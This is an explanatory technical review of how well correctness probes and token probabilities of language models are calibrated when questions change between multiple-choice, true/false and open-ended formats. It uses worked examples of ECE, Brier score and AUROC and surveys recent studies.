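# Calibration of correctness probes across multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions

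## What is a correctness probe, and when is it calibrated?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. Researchers build such probes because language models phrase wrong answers as fluently as right ones and tend to overstate their confidence when asked. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-14B trivia questions. The model answered 73% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. For a probe on the same answers, the average difference was 1.5 points.

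A user can trust a probe's probability of 0.8 only if about 80% of the answers that receive it are right. Researchers usually fit a probe on one kind of question and test it on the same kind. But the same question can be asked in multiple-choice, true/false or open-ended form, and a probe that is calibrated on one format may not be calibrated on another.

### How researchers build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, which are called the model's activations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write $h_i^{(j)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $j$. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at the last token of a passage can carry information about the whole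 passage. Most probes therefore read the last token of a passage, such as a question, a statement or an answer.

The rest of the work lies in collecting labelled cases. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and let it reason and reply. A second model graded each reply, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the researchers checked 700 gradings by hand. For each reply they stored one activation vector $h$, taken at the last token before the answer begins. They then fitted

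$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5 and a sum of 1.4 becomes about 0.8. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which for a case with grade $y$ is $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$. This loss is large when the probe gives a high probability to a wrong answer. Fitting does not change the language model. Xi and colleagues repeated the fit at every layer and chose layer 24 of 40 using held-out trivia questions.

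Raising the constant $b$ raises every probability without changing the order of the cases. The constant lets the probe match the overall share of correct answers in its training data. Some researchers omit it, as in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which describes probes that subtract the average activation instead. That suits a study of directions in activation space, but it assigns $p = 0.5$ to the average activation, whether or not half the cases are true.

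### Correct answers and true statements

A truth probe can use the same formula as a correctness probe but is trained on different cases. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on short factual statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, each labelled true or false. The model wrote none of these statements, and their labels would be the same for any model, whereas a correctness label records whether a particular model's answer was right.

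The difference affects the probabilities because the share of positive cases in a correctness probe's training data is the model's own accuracy, while the experimenter sets that share in a truth probe's data, usually at about one half. Some designs are borderline cases. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own outputs where possible, and trains a probe to tell them apart. Its stated target is answer correctness, but it is a truth probe by the definitions used here because the experimenter supplies correct and incorrect answers in equal numbers.

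In both cases the label comes from an outside answer key, not from the model's opinion of its own work. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives an example of a model that computes 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked whether that is correct, assigns a probability of 0.86 to "yes". The correctness label for that answer is still 0.

### One question in three formats

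| Format | What the prompt contains | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne, D. Perth | Whether the model picks B |
| True/false | What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Sydney. Is this correct? | Whether the proposed answer is right, or whether the model's verdict on it is |
| Open-ended | What is the capital of Australia? | Whether the model's own text names Canberra |

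In the true/false row, a probe can target either the truth of the proposed answer or the correctness of the model's verdict. If the proposed answer is false and the model replies "no", a truth probe should output a low probability and a correctness probe a high one, because the verdict is correct. The true/false format also covers bare statements, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with or without an instruction to judge them.

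In the table, Sydney is a supplied answer, meaning the experimenter put it in the prompt, while an open-ended reply is a generated answer. You can't tell from a dataset's name which kind a study used. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took the questions for *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* from MedQA, a four-option medical exam, but they used a true/false format with supplied answers, showing the model one answer at a time and asking whether it was medically correct. Bao and colleagues likewise tested their probes on one correct and one incorrect option per question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on answers sampled from the model for TriviaQA. Their MMLU and TriviaQA results therefore differ in subject matter and in the origin of the answers, as well as in format.

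Even a perfect probe would need to give different probabilities in different rows of the table, if only because a blind guess among four equally attractive options is right a quarter of the time.

### Calibration and ranking

A probe is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out correct. This definition applies to groups of cases, so a calibrated probe may not show which individual answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that is perfectly calibrated because it assigns every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

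The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $N$ cases into bins by their probability, takes the gap between the mean probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

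$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. A constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but the Brier score still penalises it for not separating right answers from wrong ones. A constant forecast of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

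$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ten invented cases show how much these measures can differ. The last row moves every score $p$ halfway towards 1, to $g(p) = (1+p)/2$.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
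| Score $p$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Shifted score $g(p)$ | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Five cases are correct and five are incorrect, which makes 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect case. The correct case has the higher score in 21 of these pairs, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Because $g$ always rises with $p$, it doesn't change the order of the cases, so AUROC is also 0.84 in the last row.

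With two equal-width bins split at 0.5, ECE is exactly 0 before the shift, because the four cases in the lower bin have a mean score of 0.25 and one is correct, while the six in the upper bin have a mean of 0.67 and four are correct. After the shift, all ten cases fall in the upper bin with a mean of 0.75, but only half are correct, so ECE rises to 0.25. The Brier score rises from 0.18 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from scoring every case 0.5.

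The ECE of 0 resulted partly from a lucky choice of bins. Putting the five lowest original scores in one bin and the five highest in the other gives an ECE of 0.11, and giving each case its own bin gives 0.38. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that binned ECE can overestimate the true error, that the best number of bins changes with the sample size, and that equal-count bins are generally less biased than equal-width ones. The problem is worst when scores bunch together. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes language models whose stated confidences fall mostly on two or three round numbers, which leaves most equal-width bins nearly empty. Among probe researchers, Xi and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and Bao and colleagues use ten equal-count bins, so a difference of a point or two between their ECE figures would mean little.

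On real data, too, better calibration does not always come with better ranking. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimated whether a model would reach the right answer while the model was still reasoning. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, the paper's simplest tracker improved the Brier score by 0.18 over a running-average baseline, but its AUROC was 0.11 below the best baseline's.

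Filtering out errors with a well-calibrated signal can still mean discarding many valid answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% with a well-calibrated signal that had an AUROC of 0.71 required discarding 52% of the valid answers.

A high AUROC can also mislead, because it usually pools answers to many questions, and a probe can then score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and also computed AUROC among answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. This within-question AUROC was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, well below the pooled figures. Their probe was good at predicting whether the model would get a question right but poor at choosing among its answers.

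### How well calibrated a probe can be in its own format

Most early work on probes reported only ranking. An exception is *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied six models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models were QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Such a chain often reaches several intermediate answers. The researchers cut each chain at words like "wait" and "alternatively", used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract and grade the answer in each piece, and stored the last layer's vector at the end of the piece. Their probe could include a small hidden layer between the activations and the output, but in many cases the search for the best settings removed it and left the plain linear formula.

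Zhang and colleagues tested each probe on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. Three of the datasets were open-ended mathematics: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AIME. The fourth, KnowLogic, consisted of multiple-choice logic questions. Their summary of the results, AUROC above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1, is roughly right. One AUROC, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic, was 0.67. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K, from 0.03 to 0.13 on MATH, from 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME and from 0.03 to 0.10 on KnowLogic. The AIME figures are unreliable because the test set had at most 30 problems.

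That last probe is calibrated but not very informative. Its ECE was 0.07, but its Brier score was 0.23. About 44% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct, and a constant forecast of 0.44 would get a Brier score of about 0.25 on data with that mix.

Strong models get most intermediate answers right, so Zhang and colleagues also weighted correct and incorrect cases differently in the loss to balance them when fitting these probes. Weighting the correct cases by a factor $k$ multiplies the odds in an ideal probe's output by $k$, which on its own would spoil calibration. But they also tuned a second factor, and the two could nearly cancel. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the class weight was about 0.41 and the tuned factor was 3, for a product of 1.2. The probes' low ECE is therefore not evidence that class weighting alone preserves calibration.

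Later probes had lower calibration error. Xi and colleagues' probes had an ECE of 0.015 for Qwen3-14B and 0.023 for Ministral-3-8B on open-ended TriviaQA questions. When they used the same procedure to fit a new Qwen3-14B probe to multiple-choice MMLU questions, its ECE was 0.030 and its AUROC was 0.86. So a probe can be well calibrated in either format when it is trained and tested on that format, and these results are an approximate baseline for measuring any loss from moving a probe to another format.

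*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports similar results for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.81. Unlike most studies, it also includes a text baseline, which reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on the same task, so the activations added only a few points of AUROC.

A probe can be poorly calibrated even when it is trained and tested on the same format. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on held-out questions from the same medical exam. The mean AUROC was a respectable 0.775 in the original textbook style. Across the four models and four writing styles, however, ECE averaged 0.34 and was never below 0.19 on the full held-out set. The small training set is a likely cause. It contained 400 medical facts, each with one right and one wrong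 answer, which makes 800 vectors with thousands of entries each. With more weights than training examples, a logistic fit can separate its training data almost perfectly and push its probabilities much closer to 0 and 1 than its accuracy on new questions would justify.

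## Why does the right probability change when only the format changes?

Turning an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one changes how often the model is right, even though the subject matter stays the same. A probe that gives the question the same probability in both formats will therefore be miscalibrated in at least one of them. The cause of the change in accuracy is hard to isolate because several features of the task change together.

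| Feature | Open-ended | Four-option multiple-choice | True/false, judging the model's verdict | True/false, judging the supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options visible | None | All four | One proposed answer | One proposed answer |
| Source of the answer | The model writes it | The model picks one of the experimenter's options | The model gives a verdict | The experimenter supplies it |
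| Guessing rate | Usually near 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Does not apply |
| Share of correct cases | The model's accuracy | The model's accuracy | The model's accuracy | The experimenter's choice |
| What the grader checks | The wording or meaning of a text | A letter | "True" or "false" | Nothing, since the label comes with the answer |

A change in the share of correct answers can change the right probability by itself. Suppose a truth probe is calibrated on data in which half of the supplied answers are correct, and a new dataset contains three wrong answers for every right one. If nothing else differs, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct fall by a factor of three. A probability of 0.5 should become 0.25, and 0.8 should become 0.57.

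### What guessing alone does

Suppose a model knows the answer to a question with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random among $m$ options. "Knows" here means that the model would give the right answer without seeing any options. Its accuracy is then

$$a_m = q + \frac{1-q}{m}.$$

A blind guess on an open-ended question is almost never right, so accuracy is $q$. With $q = 0.4$, accuracy is $0.40$ on an open-ended question, $0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55$ with four options, and $0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.70$ on a true/false question.

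A probe calibrated on open-ended questions gives this case a probability of 0.40. If its output stays the same when the format changes, it is underconfident by 0.15 with four options and by 0.30 with two. A probe calibrated on four-option questions gives the case 0.55, and one calibrated on true/false verdicts gives it 0.70. If their outputs stay the same on open-ended questions, where the model's accuracy is still 0.40, they are overconfident by the same amounts.

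The error is $(1-q)/m$, so it is largest on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly in open-ended form. With four options, it is 0.25 when $q = 0$ and 0.05 when $q = 0.8$. Over a whole dataset, the transferred probe's ECE is the model's open-ended error rate divided by $m$. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of its trivia questions correctly, so adding four options to every question would give an ECE of about $0.27/4 \approx 0.07$, compared with the 0.015 that Xi and colleagues measured in the original format.

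Guessing lowers AUROC too, even for a probe that detects knowledge perfectly. Suppose a model can reliably answer 40% of the questions and only guess at the rest, and a probe separates the two groups without error. On open-ended questions, where guesses are always wrong in this example, the AUROC is 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are correct by luck, but the probe gives them the same low score as the wrong answers. AUROC falls to 0.86, and with two options it falls to 0.79. A drop in AUROC after a change of format therefore doesn't prove that the probe has become worse at detecting the model's knowledge.

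Some open-ended questions are also easy to get right by guessing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor of whether a model can answer a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they mention the request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a model picking integers at random would get right about 75% of the time.

All of these figures assume that the probe's output doesn't depend on the options. If the probe reads activations after the options, its output might reflect part of the change in accuracy, and only an experiment can show how much.

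### Accuracy on the same questions with and without options

The guessing formula can be checked against studies that asked the same questions with and without answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC News reports. It collected 850 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair given with five options and the other without. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the chatbots was the same in both formats.

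The gap is larger in environmental science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) hid the options from 670 four-option calculation problems and had the model write a program to compute each answer. The table compares the two studies with the guessing formula. For the calculation problems, it uses the most lenient grading, which accepts any value within 20% of the reference.

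| Questions and model | Accuracy without options | Prediction if options only allow guessing | Accuracy with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, six chatbots | 70–71% | 76–77% | 86.9% |
| Calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9% | 71.4% | 94.5% |
| Calculation, GPT-5.5 | 53.0% | 64.8% | 80.1% |
| Calculation, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 45.8% | 59.4% | 88.1% |

In every row, adding options raises accuracy by much more than guessing would. ECE is never smaller than the difference between the mean probability and the accuracy, so a probe that was calibrated on the news questions without options, and that ignored the options when they were added, would have an ECE of at least 0.16. Guessing accounts for only about 0.06 of that.

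Both comparisons change more than whether the model can see the options. The chatbots could search the web, so the options may have given them better search terms, which would not help a model answering from memory. In the environmental study, models that couldn't see the options also had to write a working program. On a separate set of problems, Ran and colleagues found that models able to code scored within about 3 points of their usual accuracy when they answered in prose instead. For weaker models, the gap is an upper bound on the effect of the format.

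A third study, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also covers true/false questions. It rewrote exam questions into four formats with three paraphrases each, and counted an item as solved if the model answered at least two of the three correctly. The small open-weight model GLM4-9B solved 27% of the items in open-ended form, 25% as fill-in-the-blank, 48% as multiple-choice and 63% as true/false. Applied to the open-ended rate of 27%, the guessing formula predicts 45% with four options and 63% with two.

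That agreement is partly a coincidence, because some of the source exams have up to ten options and the two-out-of-three rule makes a lucky guess less likely to count. The formula also fails for individual items. If GLM4-9B could answer about a quarter of the items without guessing, it should solve that quarter in every format, but it solved only 12% of the items in all four. The larger GLM4-32B solved 90% in at least one format and 26% in all four. A model can therefore have the accuracies that the formula predicts in two formats while solving different questions in each, which a correction based on average accuracy would miss.

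### How options help beyond guessing

The right probability changes partly because options can lead a model to the correct choice on a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Ran and colleagues looked at problems where the model's program gave a value far from the right one. When the same model saw the options, it often computed the same wrong value and picked the nearest choice. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result was not among the options and chose one anyway. On problems with several parts, one letter can also earn full credit even if the model's program gets a part wrong. A model can also work backwards by testing which listed value fits the problem.

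Rescue can make a correctness probe's estimate too low. A probe fitted on open-ended calculations might correctly detect that the calculation has gone wrong, and so give a low probability to a letter that turns out to be right.

Ruling out wrong options also raises accuracy. If a model can rule out $r$ of them, it guesses among the remaining $m - r$ options, and its accuracy becomes $q + (1-q)/(m-r)$. With $q = 0.4$ and four options, ruling out one raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60, and ruling out two raises it to 0.70.

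Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models depend on ruling out weak options. They pooled the options from five reading-comprehension questions about the same passage into one list of 20, and the model had to assign each question its answer from that list. Wrong options written for one question now appeared beside plausible answers to the others, so ruling out a few weak options no longer helped much. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the elimination credit.

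On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost only 0.03, while Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b each lost 0.24. A blind guess succeeds less often among 20 options than among four, so scores would drop slightly even if the models never used elimination. If Qwen2.5-7B had reached its four-option score of 0.70 by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, it should have scored about 0.63 with the pool, but it scored 0.47. The longer prompt does not explain the loss either, because when Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as with the original four options.

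Sometimes the options alone reveal the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test in which a model tried to answer about 12,000 four-option legal questions after seeing only the options. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model tried each item eight times with the options in different orders. It was right all eight times on 12% of the items, which would happen by chance on about one item in 65,000. It was never right on 29%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The true guessing rate therefore varies from question to question, and replacing $1/m$ with a higher average would still give many questions the wrong probability.

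### How options mislead

The guessing formula assumes that a model which can answer a question unaided will also pick the right option. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) reports exceptions among five commercial models answering questions about long audio recordings. In 21% of cases the model passed in both formats, and in 19% it was right only with options. In another 6% it gave a good open-ended answer but picked the wrong option. (Most of the other cases were open-ended answers that earned only partial credit.) So when a model's open-ended answer was clearly good, it still picked a wrong option more than a fifth of the time. On one item that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

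Models may also prefer certain letters or positions. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made D the correct answer to every question and then swapped options A and B. Swapping two wrong options should make no difference, but it significantly changed the distribution of answers in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4 showed no significant effect on the two datasets where its accuracy was highest. When D was always correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Chinese questions about maternity and infant care was 20%, below the guessing rate.

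Suzgun and colleagues rotated the correct answer through all five letters so that a model's preference for one letter would cancel out on average. The preference still affects individual questions. A model that always answers A when it has to guess is right whenever A is correct and wrong otherwise. A calibrated probe could still give all of these guesses a probability of 0.2, but only as long as A is the correct answer to a fifth of the questions in the test set.

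### How the grading rule changes the target

A multiple-choice answer can be graded by checking its letter against the key, but an open-ended answer needs a rule for what counts as correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much that rule matters. They collected short free-text answers from five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their default rule accepts an answer if it equals a reference answer or if one contains the other, ignoring case and punctuation. This rule would accept "Canberra, Australia" when the reference is "Canberra", but exact match would reject it.

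Across three datasets, switching to exact match lowered the mean accuracy of the same answers from 0.493 to 0.387. A probe that was perfectly calibrated under the original rule would be overconfident by 0.106 on average under exact match. This is about two thirds of the error that the guessing formula predicts for a move between open-ended and four-option questions at $q = 0.4$.

A stricter grading rule can also make a score look better calibrated. One score in this study was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, given only the question. This score was usually below the model's accuracy, so when exact match lowered the accuracy, the two moved closer together. The confidence that the models stated in words was above their accuracy on every dataset, so the same change increased its calibration error. Exact match shifted the comparison in favour of the token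 probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, although both scores stayed the same.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studies calibration on multiple-choice questions partly because metrics for grading open-ended text often disagree and can reverse a study's conclusions. Careful grading by meaning reduces this problem. All three language models that graded the 850 news answers agreed on 805 of them, and using a different one of them as the grader changed measured accuracy by less than a percentage point.

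Multiple-choice labels also contain errors. Ran and colleagues found likely defects in the answer keys of 19 of the 67 templates behind their problems. Removing these raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points without options but by only 2 to 6 points with them, since a model that sees the options can still choose the letter that a faulty key marks correct. After they also adjusted for guessing, the gap between the formats fell from 20 to 39 points to 12 to 27 points. About a third of the apparent format effect was thus due to labelling errors.

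### How the models' own token probabilities behave

Researchers tested token probabilities across formats before they tested probes that way. On a multiple-choice question, one can treat the probability that the model gives to each letter as its confidence in that option. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with models of up to 52 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, and calibration improved with model size.

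Calibration got worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full, partly because a written answer has many equivalent forms. If a model divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", neither string's probability is the probability that the answer is right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also hurt accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. A model can do well on ordinary options by comparing a few concrete answers, but with "none of the above" it must also judge whether each answer is correct.

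In the true/false version, the model judged whether a proposed answer was true. The proposed answers for each question were the correct one and one randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. But when the proposed answer came from the model itself and the prompt contained no worked examples, calibration was poor and most probabilities were close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge because they lie close to its boundary between true and false. So good calibration on supplied answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on generated ones, even when the prompt has the same form.

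The good calibration on lettered options has not carried over to chat models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six recent models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On lettered MMLU questions, tuning and the chat format together raised ECE by about 0.16 on average. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

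To isolate the effect of an answer's origin, researchers in the same study placed an identical answer in either the user's message or the assistant's reply and asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The question and answer were the same in both cases, so the right probability was also the same, and at least one of the two scores had to be wrong.

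Kim and Kang held even more constant by fixing each free-text answer and its grade and changing only the text before the answer. The answer's average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The score went from mostly underconfident to overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed how the scores ranked the answers as well as the level of the scores.

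Part of the rise occurs because a model that always writes the most likely next token selects an answer that scores well under the prompt it was given. Kim and Kang compared two answers that the same model had given under different prompts. When both were scored under one of those prompts, the answer generated from it had a token probability 0.19 higher. When both were scored after the bare question, which had produced neither answer, their probabilities were almost equal. A threshold chosen for generated answers would therefore be too strict for supplied ones.

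Multiple-choice scores were more stable when the prompt changed. The token score's ECE moved by 0.29 on average, up or down, with free-text answers and by 0.07 with lettered options, and most of the 0.07 came from one model, Qwen3.5-9B. An instruction in the prompt explains more of the difference between formats than the options do. The plainer of the two multiple-choice prompts told the model to reply with a letter only, and when the free-text baseline included a similar instruction to give only a short answer, the change in ECE shrank from 0.29 to 0.11.

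A correction fitted under one prompt did not work under the other. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to probabilities on labelled cases. When they fitted and tested the curve under the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.20 after the bare question and 0.17 after the original prompt. Applying either curve to the other prompt's scores raised the Brier score to about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The answers and their grades were identical under both prompts, so the increase came entirely from the text around the answers.

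## What happens when a probe moves between multiple-choice and open-ended answers?

In the most direct test so far, a probe trained on multiple-choice answers did badly on open-ended ones, while transfer in the opposite direction worked better. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested six models that are now old: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. No later study seems to have repeated the transfer test on newer models and published ECE or Brier scores, although two have compared the formats in other ways.

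### Training on one format and testing on the other

Kapoor and colleagues tested their estimators on MMLU questions with and without the answer options. With options, an answer counted as correct if its first token was the right letter. Without them, the model wrote its own answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether that answer was equivalent to the text of the correct option. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so each question had one answer and one grade in each format.

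The paper compared three ways of predicting the grade. The simplest was a frozen probe, a small neural network whose input was the unmodified model's last-layer activations after the question and the model's own answer.

Another estimator put the same network on top of a model modified by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains a small number of added weights. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

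$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the value used here, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The constant $\alpha$, which scales the change, was 32. The added weights alter the activations, so training can make information about correctness easier for the network to extract.

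The last estimator combined LoRA with a prompt, a question after each answer about whether it was correct. The possible replies were "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and training adjusted the added weights so that the probabilities of these replies predicted the grades. Under this report's definitions, only the frozen probe is a correctness probe, because LoRA changes the model's activations. A LoRA estimator also needs a second set of weights, since the original model still has to write the answers.

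The training data came from about 20,000 graded answers to questions in 16 other collections, covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues describe the transferred estimators as fine-tuned on one version of MMLU, but MMLU is not on their list of training data. So every estimator was tested on new subject matter and, in the transfer test, on a new format too. Comparing an estimator trained in the test format with one trained in the other format still shows the effect of format, because both were tested on the same new subjects. The change of subject also seems to have done little harm to LoRA with a prompt. It performed about equally well across MMLU's broad subject groups, including the social sciences, which were almost entirely absent from the training data.

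The frozen probe did not generalise well from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. LoRA with a prompt did almost as well in a new format as in the one it was trained on. When trained only on multiple-choice answers, it even did better on open-ended answers than a frozen probe trained on them. The fine-tuned estimators too found it harder to move from multiple-choice to open-ended answers than the reverse, but they often still beat a baseline that asked the unmodified model whether the answer was true. The transfer results are plotted as bars without printed values, so the order of the estimators is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

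The frozen probe was weak on open-ended questions even when Kapoor and colleagues trained and tested it in that format. It beat the simpler baselines when trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, but good performance on open-ended questions required both LoRA and the prompt. The transfer test didn't include a version with LoRA but no prompt, so it can't show which of the two made the estimator transfer better between formats.

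### How much miscalibration the reported figures hide

Kapoor and colleagues measured ECE after temperature scaling, which can hide part of the error caused by a new format. Temperature scaling divides the number $z$ inside the sigmoid by a constant $T$:

$$p_T = \sigma(z/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from it. No value of $T$ moves a probability across 0.5.

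In the earlier guessing example, an estimator calibrated on multiple-choice answers gave a probability of 0.55 to a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time without options, an error of 0.15. If researchers choose $T$ using open-ended answers, the best choice is a very large $T$, which moves the probability toward 0.5 and the error toward 0.10. If they choose $T$ using multiple-choice answers, on which the estimator is already calibrated, $T$ stays near 1 and the error stays at 0.15.

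Kapoor and colleagues held out 2,000 cases from their training collection to set the temperature, but they do not say which format these cases had in the transfer test. Their ECE figures may therefore be lower than a user would see after moving an estimator to a format for which the user has no labelled answers.

Another result in the study shows that calibration can get much worse while AUROC barely changes. During LoRA training, the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's predictions of its answer close to those of the original model. Averaged over the six models, removing this penalty lowered AUROC only from 0.716 to 0.702 but raised ECE from 0.108 to 0.299.

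The other result comes from 62 easy programming problems. Neither the training data nor the data used to set the temperature contained any code.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.70 | 0.56 |

LoRA with a prompt still ranked correct programs above incorrect ones fairly well, but its probabilities were far too high. Only 21% of Mistral 7B Instruct's programs worked, but if the method was overconfident throughout, it gave them an average probability of about 0.77. The AUROC for Llama 2 is imprecise because the model solved only two problems. This test changed both the subject matter and the answer format, so it doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

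### What the frozen probe may have learned

Classifiers without access to the model's internal state did about as well as the frozen probe on open-ended MMLU. Kapoor and colleagues trained these classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The result held for both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The probe's performance is therefore no evidence that it detected whether the model knew the answer, although the probe may have relied on different information from the embeddings.

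A classifier can learn from the text alone which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to keeping a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language. Someone with that record can predict errors by recognising the language, without understanding a word. To measure how well a classifier can predict errors this way, they trained LoRA with a prompt on altered data. They kept each question and the grade of the model's original answer but replaced the answer with an incorrect option, so that only the question could help to predict the grade.

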